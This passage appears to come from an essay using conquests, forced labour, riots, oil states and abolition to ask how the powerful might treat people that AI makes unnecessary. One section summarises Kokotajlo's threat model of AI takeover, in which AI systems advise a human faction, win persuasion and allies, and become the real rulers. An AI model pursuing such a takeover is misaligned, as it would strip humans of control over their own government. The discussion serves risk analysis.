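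### Mexico and Peru

Unlike England's kings, who already ruled the people they taxed, the Spaniards who invaded Mexico and Peru were a few hundred men facing empires of millions. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) outlines both conquests to draw lessons about AI, and warns that he is not a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés entered the city by asking for an audience with the emperor, then took him hostage and tried to rule through him. In 1520 the inhabitants besieged the Spaniards in the palace, who fought their way out with heavy losses and found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

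Francisco Pizarro invaded Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and just as the Inca emperor was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed his escort, captured him and gave orders through him for months. After killing him, Pizarro allied with some Inca generals and took the capital. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital and retreated. The Spaniards did not gain full control until 1572.

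Steel, horses and guns gave the Spaniards a real but limited advantage. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that their guns took two minutes to reload, that many of the men died in battle and that they came close to being wiped out several times. Many Spaniards even gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

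Disease caused much of the damage. Smallpox spread through Mexico between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlán and his return, killing people on both sides. The Franciscan friar Motolinia wrote that in many places everyone in a house died, and that survivors pulled the houses down over the bodies because there were too many to bury. The epidemic also destroyed the Aztec army's chain of command.

The Spanish conquerors wanted tribute and labour, and a few hundred men could not have farmed or mined these countries themselves. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards left most local rulers in place at first and took over the existing systems of tribute and compulsory labour. In regions the Aztecs had conquered earlier, one empire replaced another. The Spaniards gave the Tlaxcalans favoured status and better treatment, but broke treaties with their allies once the Aztecs had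 lost.

Most survivors therefore stayed where they were, as taxpayers and forced labourers. But disease reduced the population enormously, and the Spaniards lost workers and tribute as a result. Olson's settled bandit would have wanted to prevent those losses, but the Spaniards had no cure. A ruler's interest in keeping people productive protects them only from harm that the ruler knows how to prevent.

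### Treaties and wars in North America

In the early United States, the gap in power between the federal government and Native nations was much smaller than it later became. The government had little money and no standing army. It feared an invasion from Canada and saw Native nations as possible allies or dangerous enemies. By 1790 it had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against white intruders on Native land than pay for the wars they provoked. Trade with Native people, especially in furs, was also profitable.

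Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask in *Raid or Trade?* why violence increased if both sides preferred a settlement. In their model, as The American Conservative explains it, the choice between raiding and trading depends on how difficult each is. Better weapons make raiding easier, while clear land rights that other tribes recognise make bargaining easier.

In an invented example, a piece of land is worth 100 units to whoever holds it. If settlers fight a tribe for it, they have a 70 percent chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 20. The settlers expect to gain 50 from a war and the tribe expects to gain 10, so both prefer a sale to a war at any price between 10 and 50. If taxpayers elsewhere provide an army, the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 percent and their own costs fall to zero. They now expect to gain 90 from a war, so they will pay at most 10 for the land. The tribe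 expects to lose 10 by fighting and would be better off leaving without payment.

Even then, both sides would prefer a deal if bargaining involved no losses. But avoiding a war now saves them a combined 20 units, down from 40. If bargaining would lose them more than 20, for example because neither side trusts the other's promises, they fight.

The record roughly follows this pattern. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney, who links the change to the standing army that the United States set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Settlers no longer had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. They could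 lobby Washington to seize it, and army officers needed battles to win promotion. Prices may have fallen as the example predicts, since *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for Native land.

The standing army can't be the whole explanation, because soldiers had already marched the Cherokee out of Georgia in the 1830s. Demand for land also mattered. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and Native nations became more likely to lose land once even a few settlers lived in the next county. The Cherokee had productive farms, and prospectors found gold on part of their territory. In Michigan, where settlers wanted the land less, officials also pressed Native communities to move west. Most refused, and only 651 of about 8,000 people left. By 1850, about 6,000 lived there on reservations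 or on land they had bought, partly with money the government paid them for land they had ceded earlier.

The federal government was supposed to protect Native people as well as buy their land. An 1807 law allowed it to remove squatters by force, but it rarely did. The squatters gained political influence, and in 1841 Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they had occupied. Native people had much less influence over Congress, which did not make all of them citizens until 1924.

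Treaties also lost their value as settlers grew stronger. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California signed treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and reserved 8.5 million for them. Some of the reserved land contained minerals, and a California senator argued that the whole army could not keep miners out. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost their land without payment. In 1871, Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations.

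Native people could sometimes move west, but settlers later wanted that land too. Many nations kept reservations, but the government often shrank them when someone found something valuable there. Early on, settlers bought furs from Native people and needed them as allies. Later, settlers mainly wanted farmland and had enough farmers of their own to work it.

### The invasion of the Moriori

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. Davis and Solomon write in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, that the Moriori had a solemn vow of peace known as Nunuku's Law. An ancestor, Nunuku-whenua, had banned killing after seeing bloody fighting between groups on the islands.

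In 1835 two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, who had left northern Taranaki because of warfare, decided to settle in the Chatham Islands. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the ship *Rodney* carried them over in two trips. About 470 people landed on 17 November, most of them sick after a crowded voyage without enough food or water. About 430 more arrived on 5 December.

Those eighteen days might have been the Moriori's best chance to resist. They outnumbered the invaders almost two to one even after the second landing, so they would have outnumbered the first group by more than three to one. The invaders had guns and recent experience of war, but most were ill. A Moriori council met at Te Awapātiki and decided that its people would not kill.

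The invading chiefs then walked across the land to claim it. In keeping with their own custom, they killed about one in every five or six Moriori and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, according to Te Ara, and only 101 people were alive in 1862. The first attacks killed about 300 people at most, so some four fifths of the recorded deaths came later. Captors killed some of these people, many died of diseases Europeans had brought, and others died of *kongenge*, or despair.

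The Moriori almost died out even though their invaders put them to work, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that people are safe if the strong want their labour. But the invaders, about 900 settlers, could farm and fish for themselves, so they had much less reason to keep their captives alive than the Spaniards had in Mexico.

The Moriori also had no one to protect them. Britain claimed authority over New Zealand through a treaty of 1840, but the Moriori remained enslaved until 1863. From the 1850s, their elders petitioned the governor to return their land, but in 1870 a court awarded nearly all of it to the invaders. The Moriori survived as a people, although many New Zealanders believed they had died out in 1933.

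The Moriori's refusal to kill also complicates Hobbes's argument that the weakest can always threaten the strongest. They had the numbers to make such a threat but chose not to, and nobody can know whether fighting would have saved them.

### What writers on AI take from conquest

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors because he disagreed with people who think that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He argues that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the region beforehand and its members fight each other. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war among themselves.

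In Kokotajlo's account, a military takeover depends largely on persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight, and people follow whoever they expect others to follow. He imagines AI systems that advise one human faction, help it to win and become the real rulers in the process. Better software for flying drones, aiming guns or spreading propaganda might be enough, without any spectacular new weapon.

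Cortés's alliances may be a more relevant precedent for the least capable people than his weapons. He found support among people who resented Aztec rule, and poor people who resent their own government might likewise support an AI, or its owners, if promised better terms. Tlaxcala gained from siding with Cortés, but the broken treaties suggest that allies should expect less once the winner no longer needs them.

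One objection is that Kokotajlo picked conquests that succeeded. He replies that several such conquerors from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar story elsewhere, and found Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. This is better than choosing all three afterwards, but he was still looking for a success. Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. If that guess is right, two out of eight to fourteen expeditions conquered an empire.

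Critics also told him that disease had contributed much to the conquests. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign partly supports the broader conclusion, since no epidemic or civil war helped the Portuguese and some of their enemies had more cannons than they did. But Albuquerque wanted only ports, so his success is weaker evidence of how a small force could take a whole country.

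The Spanish conquerors were also human, so they depended on the people they conquered for food, servants and interpreters, and those people could kill them. An AI would have none of these needs, although it might at first depend on people for electricity and repairs. An AI with plenty of robots would in this respect be more like the American settlers, who brought their own workforce.

The Spaniards had an advantage as a group, but the average Spaniard was probably no cleverer than the average Aztec. Their advantage came from equipment, experience and organisation, which other people can learn to copy. People could not close a gap in mental ability with a superintelligent AI in the same way. The comparison also fits poorly with a poor person in a rich country today, who lacks the Aztecs' army and treasury but may have relatives, a vote and courts that treat her as a citizen.

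Optimistic writers also choose their cases selectively. Thompson cites Barzel's article to support the idea that rulers with a lasting stake in their subjects treat them better, and Anderson and McChesney's as an example of cooperation without a state. Both articles contain evidence for these claims, but England's Jews ended up poor and in exile, and the Native nations that had signed treaties later faced war and confiscation. In both cases, the strong cooperated for a long time and stopped when cooperation no longer benefited them.

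### The five cases compared

| | Gap in power | What the strong wanted | Could the weak leave? | Allies or protector | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central African producers** | Moderate | Goods | Unclear, but they could stop producing for trade | None | Homes, and payment for their goods |
| **England's Jews** | Almost total | Tax on lending | Not with most of their wealth | The king, until about 1239 | Part of their income at first, very little by 1290 |
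| **Mexico and Peru** | Large in weapons, reversed in numbers | Tribute and labour | A few retreated | Some allied with the Spaniards | Much of their land and many local rulers, under tribute and forced labour |
| **Native North Americans** | Small at first, later very large | Furs and allies, then land | Westward, for a time | The federal government, unreliably | Reservations and some payments |
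| **Moriori** | Large in weapons, reversed in numbers | Land, and some labour | No | None until 1863 | Almost nothing |

Whether the stronger side wanted a group's work predicts these outcomes better than the size of the gap in power, though it fails for the Moriori. The gap in power does not explain the outcomes. England's kings had nearly complete power over the Jews but protected them for more than a century and a half, and the Moriori outnumbered the people who enslaved them.

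The cases differ most clearly in how easily the strong could replace the people under their power. Central African middlemen relied on the producers, and Cortés's men could not have farmed Mexico themselves, so they traded with the people they needed or taxed them. England's kings taxed the Jews while they needed them and expelled them after other lenders had arrived. American settlers and the Māori invaders could work the land themselves, and they displaced or nearly destroyed the people who lived there. If AI could do almost everyone's work, most people would become easy to replace, which was the more dangerous position in these cases.

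But five cases can't establish this. Someone who already knows the outcomes can usually find a factor that fits them. If five yes-or-no factors had nothing to do with the outcomes, and each was as likely to be present as absent in any given case, there would still be about a 28 percent chance that at least one of them perfectly separated the five cases by outcome. Disease also caused so many of the deaths in Mexico, Peru and the Chathams that the conquerors' motives may have mattered less than they seem to. And historians have more to write about when a strong people attacks a weak one than when it leaves its neighbours alone, so famous cases probably make the strong look more dangerous than they usually are.

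## Statistical studies of taxation, forced labour and political rights

Statistical studies partly avoid the bias towards famous cases because they compare many villages, districts or countries, including those where little happened. Research on eastern Congo and colonial Peru measures what armed groups and governments took from people who could not stop them. Studies of riots, mass armies and protest campaigns examine how ordinary people won voting rights or money from elites. Research on oil examines how governments act when they do not need their people's taxes. Across these studies, the weaker side is mostly ordinary people without weapons or much property, not the very poorest, and the coercers are always human.

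### Armed groups and minerals in eastern Congo

Olson's theory of the settled bandit is hard to test because states collect most statistics, so few exist for places without a working state. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) tested part of the theory in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas to armed groups.

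Some of these groups look a lot like governments. By 2017 one of them controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It counted the population, collected a monthly poll tax and punished theft. It also chose a business tax rate that could compete with the official one.

Ten surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, where elders and miners helped them work out who had controlled the village and its mines in every year from 1995 to 2013. Sánchez de la Sierra then used jumps in the prices of two minerals, gold and coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics. In 2000, speculation around Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose steeply after 2006. Porters carry coltan out of the hills in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so a roadblock is enough to tax it. Gold is easier to hide, because a miner may find only a few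 grams in a day and can swallow them.

Congolese armed groups had little influence on either price, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare changes in coltan areas when the coltan price rose with changes in other areas over the same years. For example, if armed groups' share of coltan mines rose from 30 to 50 percent and their share of other mines rose from 30 to 38 percent, he would attribute 12 of the 20 percentage points to the rise in the coltan price.

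The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold areas. But armed groups also settled at the mines, taxed the ore and guarded the miners. He estimates that doubling the coltan price raised the probability that one armed group would control a coltan mine by roughly 5 percentage points. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out.

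When gold became more valuable, armed groups could not easily tax it at the mine because miners could hide it. They sold work permits to miners instead, and moved into the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they set up tax offices and taxed food markets. Miners were therefore still taxed, but armed groups also had to tax the villagers, whom they protected.

Whether villagers gained depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings (which require an expensive payment to the bride's family) and the number of people moving in. Villages did better under militias from the area and under Congolese army units that ran protection rackets for private profit, but not under groups that represented outside interests. Households regarded village militias as legitimate in 75 percent of cases, and outside groups in 17 percent.

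This result limits the hope that Olson's theory can offer. The outside groups also taxed people and guarded mines, but their financial interest in the villages did not make the villagers better off. Militias may have done more for the villagers because they had relatives and neighbours there. An AI system that taxed humans would, like the outside groups, have no such attachment to them, unless its makers had given it some concern for people.

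The study's main weakness is its reliance on memory. Sánchez de la Sierra used American mineral prices partly because villagers' recollections of local ones were extremely unreliable. They probably remembered attacks and changes of ruler better, but they may still have got some dates wrong. His measure of welfare also misses people too poor to buy cattle or marry, so it can't show how the least capable villagers fared.

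Higher prices give a settled bandit more to tax, but they also attract rivals who may drive him out, which shortens the time he can expect to rule. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, separated these effects by studying a case in which a group lost its future tax income without losing its weapons.

In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR, a rebel group, out of villages the rebels had been taxing. The rebels withdrew into a nearby forest. The army could stop them collecting taxes but could not protect the villages, and for the next four to five years the rebels raided the people they used to tax. In each targeted village, the yearly chance of a kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 points and of rape by 18 points. A villager said that armed men who don't control a village for long pillage it because "there is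 nothing for them to save".

Henn and colleagues found that the rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who had something worth stealing, which suggests that they were not simply seeking revenge. Other rebel groups in the region did not become more violent at the same time. The average targeted village's yearly tax bill fell by about 40 percent, from $17,902 to $10,620, which now went to state officials. But villagers were in much greater danger, so a lower tax bill is not always a sign that people are safer from coercion.

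This is a closer test of Olson's argument about time than the price study, though it concerns one military operation against one group. The rebels raided people they could no longer tax but whose goods they still needed. A government with a large income from AI would be in the opposite position, able to tax people but with little need to. The raids are therefore better evidence about a state or company that is losing control than about one that is rich and secure.

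### Forced labour in Peru

The Congolese rulers mostly took a share of what people earned, but the Spanish state in colonial Peru also took people away to work. From 1573 to 1812, the mita system required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to silver mines at Potosí or mercury mines at Huancavelica. The Crown forced people to work because their labour was scarce and valuable. Epidemics had reduced the workforce and raised wages, and the Crown wanted as much silver as free workers had produced in the 1550s.

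In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) looked for lasting harm by comparing districts on either side of the mita's boundary. She chose a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and language were much the same on both sides, and where Spanish officials had set similar tribute rates in 1572, just before the mita began. If nothing else changed suddenly at the boundary, the mita probably caused any sudden difference in living standards there.

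In 2001, households in former mita districts consumed about 25 percent less. Children there were also about 6 percentage points more likely to be stunted (much shorter than normal for their age). The height result is based on more than 100,000 schoolchildren, and the consumption result on 1,000 to 1,500 households. Dell allowed for location in three different ways. Two of them show a clear gap in consumption, but the estimate from the most flexible one is too imprecise to rule out no gap.

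Dell attributes the harm to differences in land rights and roads. On her account, the colonial state wanted mita workers for itself, so it discouraged large estates inside the boundary and supported communal landholding. Outside the boundary, big landowners got secure titles and lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. After the mita ended, the government abolished communal landholding but did not give peasants enforceable titles, and others seized much of their land.

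If this account is right, the colonial state protected peasants' communal land partly because it wanted their labour, and the peasants lost that protection soon after the state stopped drafting them. Something similar could happen to people whose work AI makes unnecessary. But Peru also became independent in the 1820s, and its new government may have changed the land laws for other reasons. Dell's account of the landowners suggests that a powerful patron can protect weak people from a predatory state even if he cares little about them.

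*The long shadow of history?* (Abad and Maurer, 2025), by contrast, found that forced labour did serious harm at first, but that its effects had nearly disappeared before colonial rule ended. The study covered 500 indigenous settlements across Peru and included another system of forced labour, the encomienda, which gave individual Spaniards the right to local people's work.

Abad and Maurer's article about their research, *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), explains how the mita, Spain's forced labour draft, decayed. New settlers offered wages to attract workers. Some communities paid silver instead of sending men, and others reported suspiciously many female births, since women were exempt. People who moved to a new community escaped the draft. By the time Spain abolished the mita, it had almost no force in practice. These escape routes resemble the outside options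 in economic models of forced labour, and they worked largely because other employers still wanted workers.

Abad and Maurer also dispute the boundary itself. Dell used lists of colonial provinces to work out which modern districts had been subject to the mita, but a province's territory shifted as its people moved. When Abad and Maurer matched individual settlements to modern districts, they found communities with and without forced labour mixed together. They also say that the historians Dell cites never claimed that Spain restricted large estates to protect its supply of mita workers.

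This criticism seriously weakens Dell's explanation, including the part about peasants losing their land once the state stopped drafting them. But it does not fully explain her results, because random mistakes about which districts belonged to the mita would usually hide a real difference rather than create one. Something else may have differed across the line she drew. Abad and Maurer tested for lasting effects on population, landownership, literacy, roads and night-time lighting, which do not directly measure household consumption or children's height. Dell disagreed with their interpretation, and the question remains open.

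Even if the harm did last, a government willing to pay could repair some of it. *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies* (Agüero and Campanario, 2023) found that the gap between mita districts and others had grown over two decades, but that the Peruvian government's cash payments to poor households had closed it for the youngest and poorest.

### Riots and the vote

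A crowd can sometimes force a government to take notice, but it may have gone home by next month. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that this is why elites extend the vote. Suppose a revolution would give the poor 20 units a year permanently. The rich could offer them 30 units a year, but would probably stop paying once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote is a more credible offer because it is harder to take back.

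In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested this argument on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, which spread across much of England. Many rioters broke threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. The general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on the reform bill, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

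Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the change from 1830 to 1831 in the share of each constituency's seats won by supporters of reform. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in the simplest estimates.

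Places with many riots might have been turning towards reform anyway. The riots spread along roads, so Aidt and Franck dealt with this by predicting the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time to Sevenoaks, close to where the riots began. They then compared constituencies using these predictions instead of the actual numbers. This raised the estimated effect enough to account for all of the reformers' gains. Constituencies near the riots had also not been more favourable to reform in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots.

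The Swing riots increased other people's political power but did not win the rioters the vote, which makes them a less promising precedent for people who lose work to machines. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to people with enough property, and the electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. The Whigs, who passed the Act, also put down the riots by force. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

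The study's main weakness is that it can't show why voters changed their minds. Fear of revolution is one explanation, but the riots may also have convinced some voters that the old system governed badly. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), a later study of a parliamentary vote held in March 1831, before the election, Aidt and Franck pointed to peaceful agitation and mass support for reform. But Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

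Acemoglu and Robinson's theory depends on the threat to the government being real. In 1830 the government needed human soldiers to suppress the riots, and could not be sure that the unrest would stay in the countryside. A government with machine police might have less reason to offer concessions. If the theory is right, people who expect to lose the ability to threaten a government should try to win lasting rights before they lose it.

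### Soldiers for the state and soldiers who refuse

The Swing labourers could only disrupt the state, but in 1914 European governments badly needed men like them to fight. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied what governments gave in return, following top tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries.

Before the First World War, top rates of income tax were low even in countries where most men could vote. They then rose much more in countries that fought with mass armies than in those that stayed out. The top American rate went from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that voters and politicians thought fairness required taxing the rich more, because the state had forced ordinary men to risk their lives while many of the rich stayed at home and profited from wartime demand.

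Most of this evidence comes from the two world wars, which makes it hard to separate the effect of conscription from the effects of other wartime changes. Governments also needed huge sums to pay for these wars, and the rich had money to tax. Countries that mobilised more men usually spent more too. High taxes on the rich don't necessarily help the least capable, since a wartime government may spend the revenue on munitions.

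Scheve and Stasavage also studied why mass armies existed. Their 2014 article with Massimiliano Onorato, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways allowed governments to move and feed enormous armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from far away made such armies less useful. Ordinary people's value as soldiers had therefore fallen in the great powers long before machines could replace most of their work.

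The United States shows what can happen after this kind of leverage disappears. In 1971 it lowered the voting age to 18, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973 but kept the voting age at 18. The top income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1988. Many other things changed in those years, so the end of the draft may have had little to do with the fall. But the example suggests that a right people won because the state needed them can outlast that need, and that tax rates are much easier to reverse.

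Soldiers can also protect people by refusing to shoot at them. In their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people are willing to join them. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, so soldiers are more reluctant to attack it. Workers and officials in the crowd can also stop working. Campaigns that persuaded soldiers or police to change sides succeeded far more often than those that did not.

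Nonviolent campaigns have become much less successful since then. In the 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that about 65 percent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns had fallen further, to 8 percent. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 1.3 percent of the population, down from 2.7 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned to divide and outlast protesters. The decline began before the recent advances in AI, and AI surveillance could make it worse.

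We can't tell from these figures how much success is due to nonviolence or to soldiers changing sides. People may choose peaceful protest where they already have a good chance of winning. Soldiers may also abandon a ruler because they see he is about to fall, so their defection may be partly a result of the campaign's success. But Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation gives a good reason to worry about machine soldiers. A ruler who needs 100,000 soldiers must recruit from families that may join a protest. If machines did the fighting and he needed only 500 technicians, he could choose people whose families are loyal to him.

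### States that live on oil

A government that owns oil fields can pay its police without collecting much tax from the people they control. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. They argue that its rulers depend less on the population for money, and so have less reason to answer to it.

In his 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government, and can buy support with jobs and benefits or spend more on repression. He also suggested that oil can make a country richer without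 the schooling and specialised work that may help people to organise.

Comparing countries in this way can mislead. Suppose a country with no oil scores 8 out of 10 for democracy and a country with a lot of oil scores 2. Oil would appear to lower the score by 6 points, even if the second country already scored 2 before anyone found oil there. In that case oil did not cause the difference, though it may still have kept the country from becoming more democratic later.

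In their 2011 article *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals, or to fall behind similar countries without those resources in their level of democracy. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

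Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and prices rose sharply. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made democracy less likely since about 1980, though not before. On this reading, oil harmed democracy once rulers controlled the income from it.

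That answer fits the theory of the rentier state well, but Andersen and Ross chose the dividing date after seeing the earlier results, which makes it less convincing than a prediction would have been. Menaldo argued in his 2016 book *The Institutions Curse* that the cause can run the other way, because weak governments that can't collect ordinary taxes rely on oil and minerals instead. Traviss Cassidy addressed this problem in his 2019 article *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* by using the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, because a government can't change its geology. He found that oil production hindered democracy and weakened governments' ability to collect taxes, although it also raised incomes.

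On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that oil has done some harm to democracy since the 1970s, probably more by helping existing autocrats survive than by destroying established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its experience suggests that the timing of a government's independent income matters a lot, and that citizens with secure rights can sometimes control the money.

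The armed groups in Congo behaved like small rentier states in one respect. Sánchez de la Sierra found that when the price of coltan rose, they cut back their tax offices and courts in villages near coltan mines. They could earn more by taxing ore on the road, so they had less reason to govern the villages. When the price of gold rose, they expanded their tax offices because they had to collect the money from villagers. This evidence avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries, but it concerns armed groups with rough village courts rather than elected governments.

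Some writers on AI have extended the rentier argument to an "intelligence curse", in which AI income frees governments and companies from depending on people. Oil states are a useful precedent for governments that no longer depend on people's taxes, but less so for governments that no longer depend on people for anything else, because oil states still need soldiers, clerks, doctors and cleaners, even if they hire some of them from abroad. Some oil states also share a lot of their oil money with citizens, so people who lose political influence don't necessarily go without food or housing.

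### What happens when all three needs disappear

Together, these studies suggest that people whose work, taxes and military service nobody needed would have less power to win or defend rights. Politicians would have less reason to fear strikes, and ordinary people could no longer argue that they deserve something for fighting. Governments would probably find it easier to ignore the poor. But the studies don't show that governments would seize what poor people have. The Congolese rebels plundered villages because they had lost their income, whereas a government that owned productive AI would have plenty of revenue.

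These studies may show what happens when a ruler's need for his people falls, for example from 90 percent to 60 percent, but a forecast about a population that isn't needed at all would go beyond the data. In every case, the powerful still needed people. Men dug Congo's coltan by hand and carried it out on their backs, the Spanish Crown wanted miners, the British government needed soldiers to control the riots, and oil states need people to run everything except the wells.

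Each study also measures the loss or gain of one kind of leverage while people keep the others. Suppose a government treats its people decently as long as it needs at least one of their work, their taxes or their military service. A study of countries that stopped needing conscripts would correctly find no effect, and so would a study of countries that stopped needing taxes. But anyone who added up such results would wrongly predict that people could lose all three kinds of leverage and still be treated decently. If institutions continue out of habit, as the American voting age did, adding up the results could instead make the future look worse than it will be.

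The results are also averages for villages, districts and countries, in which the poorest people have little weight. Someone too ill to work, fight or march had none of this leverage, so she would lose only the indirect protection she got from living among people who had it. None of the studies measures how much that protection helped, and none includes a case in which the ruler was a machine. They are most informative about states, less so about private owners of AI, and provide almost no evidence about AI systems that act for themselves.

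## Weak groups that kept or gained resources

People who could neither fight nor bargain have often received support anyway, sometimes from governments that gained nothing by giving it. Possible explanations include sympathy, votes (their own or other people's), other people's fear of one day needing the same protection, and usefulness to someone powerful. This section looks at enslaved people in British colonies, pensioners, people with severe disabilities, and residents of oil-rich places. People with severe disabilities come closest to the narrow meaning of "the least capable". Enslaved people had ability but no rights, many pensioners are well off, and residents of oil-rich places are mostly ordinary people whose taxes the government doesn't need.

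### Britain and slavery

Before 1807, Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade. Its ships carried 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar, largely with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. Britain also pressed other countries to stop trading in slaves, but did not succeed until 1867. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that these actions led to about 5,000 British deaths and cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income from 1975 to 1996.

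Most of the 1.8 percent was business that British traders, shippers and manufacturers lost. The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost only 0.05 percent of national income, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. The total therefore depends heavily on how much trade Britain would otherwise have kept, which nobody can observe. Britain gave up large profits from harming people, but spent much less on stopping the harm and almost nothing on supporting the people it had harmed.

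Owners received £20 million in compensation, or 40 percent of government spending in 1833, and the people they had enslaved received nothing, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). The law freed children under six but made adults go on working for their former owners as "apprentices". Bennett and Dawkins value this unpaid labour at a further £27 million. Kaufmann and Pape write that Parliament paid the owners largely because its upper-class members did not want to set a precedent against private property. Some optimists about AI expect property owners to protect one another, and they did so here, but the property they were protecting was enslaved people.

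Sympathy alone was not enough to end slavery. Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but no significant movement against it emerged until the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making sense of moral change*, an interviewee describes the same gap between people's ideals and what they feel compelled to do.

The people who acted were mainly Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery. They also likened the slaves' treatment to their own, since the law barred them from universities and many public offices. The Reform Act of 1832 gave many Dissenters the vote but left the Swing rioters without it. Dissenters then made up about 21 percent of the electorate, enough to decide which of two evenly matched parties governed. In 1833 abolitionists brought Parliament petitions with nearly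 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters.

Conviction seems to have mattered in Parliament too. Britain's naval patrols against slavers were expensive, and some members tried to end them. A study by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping the patrols.

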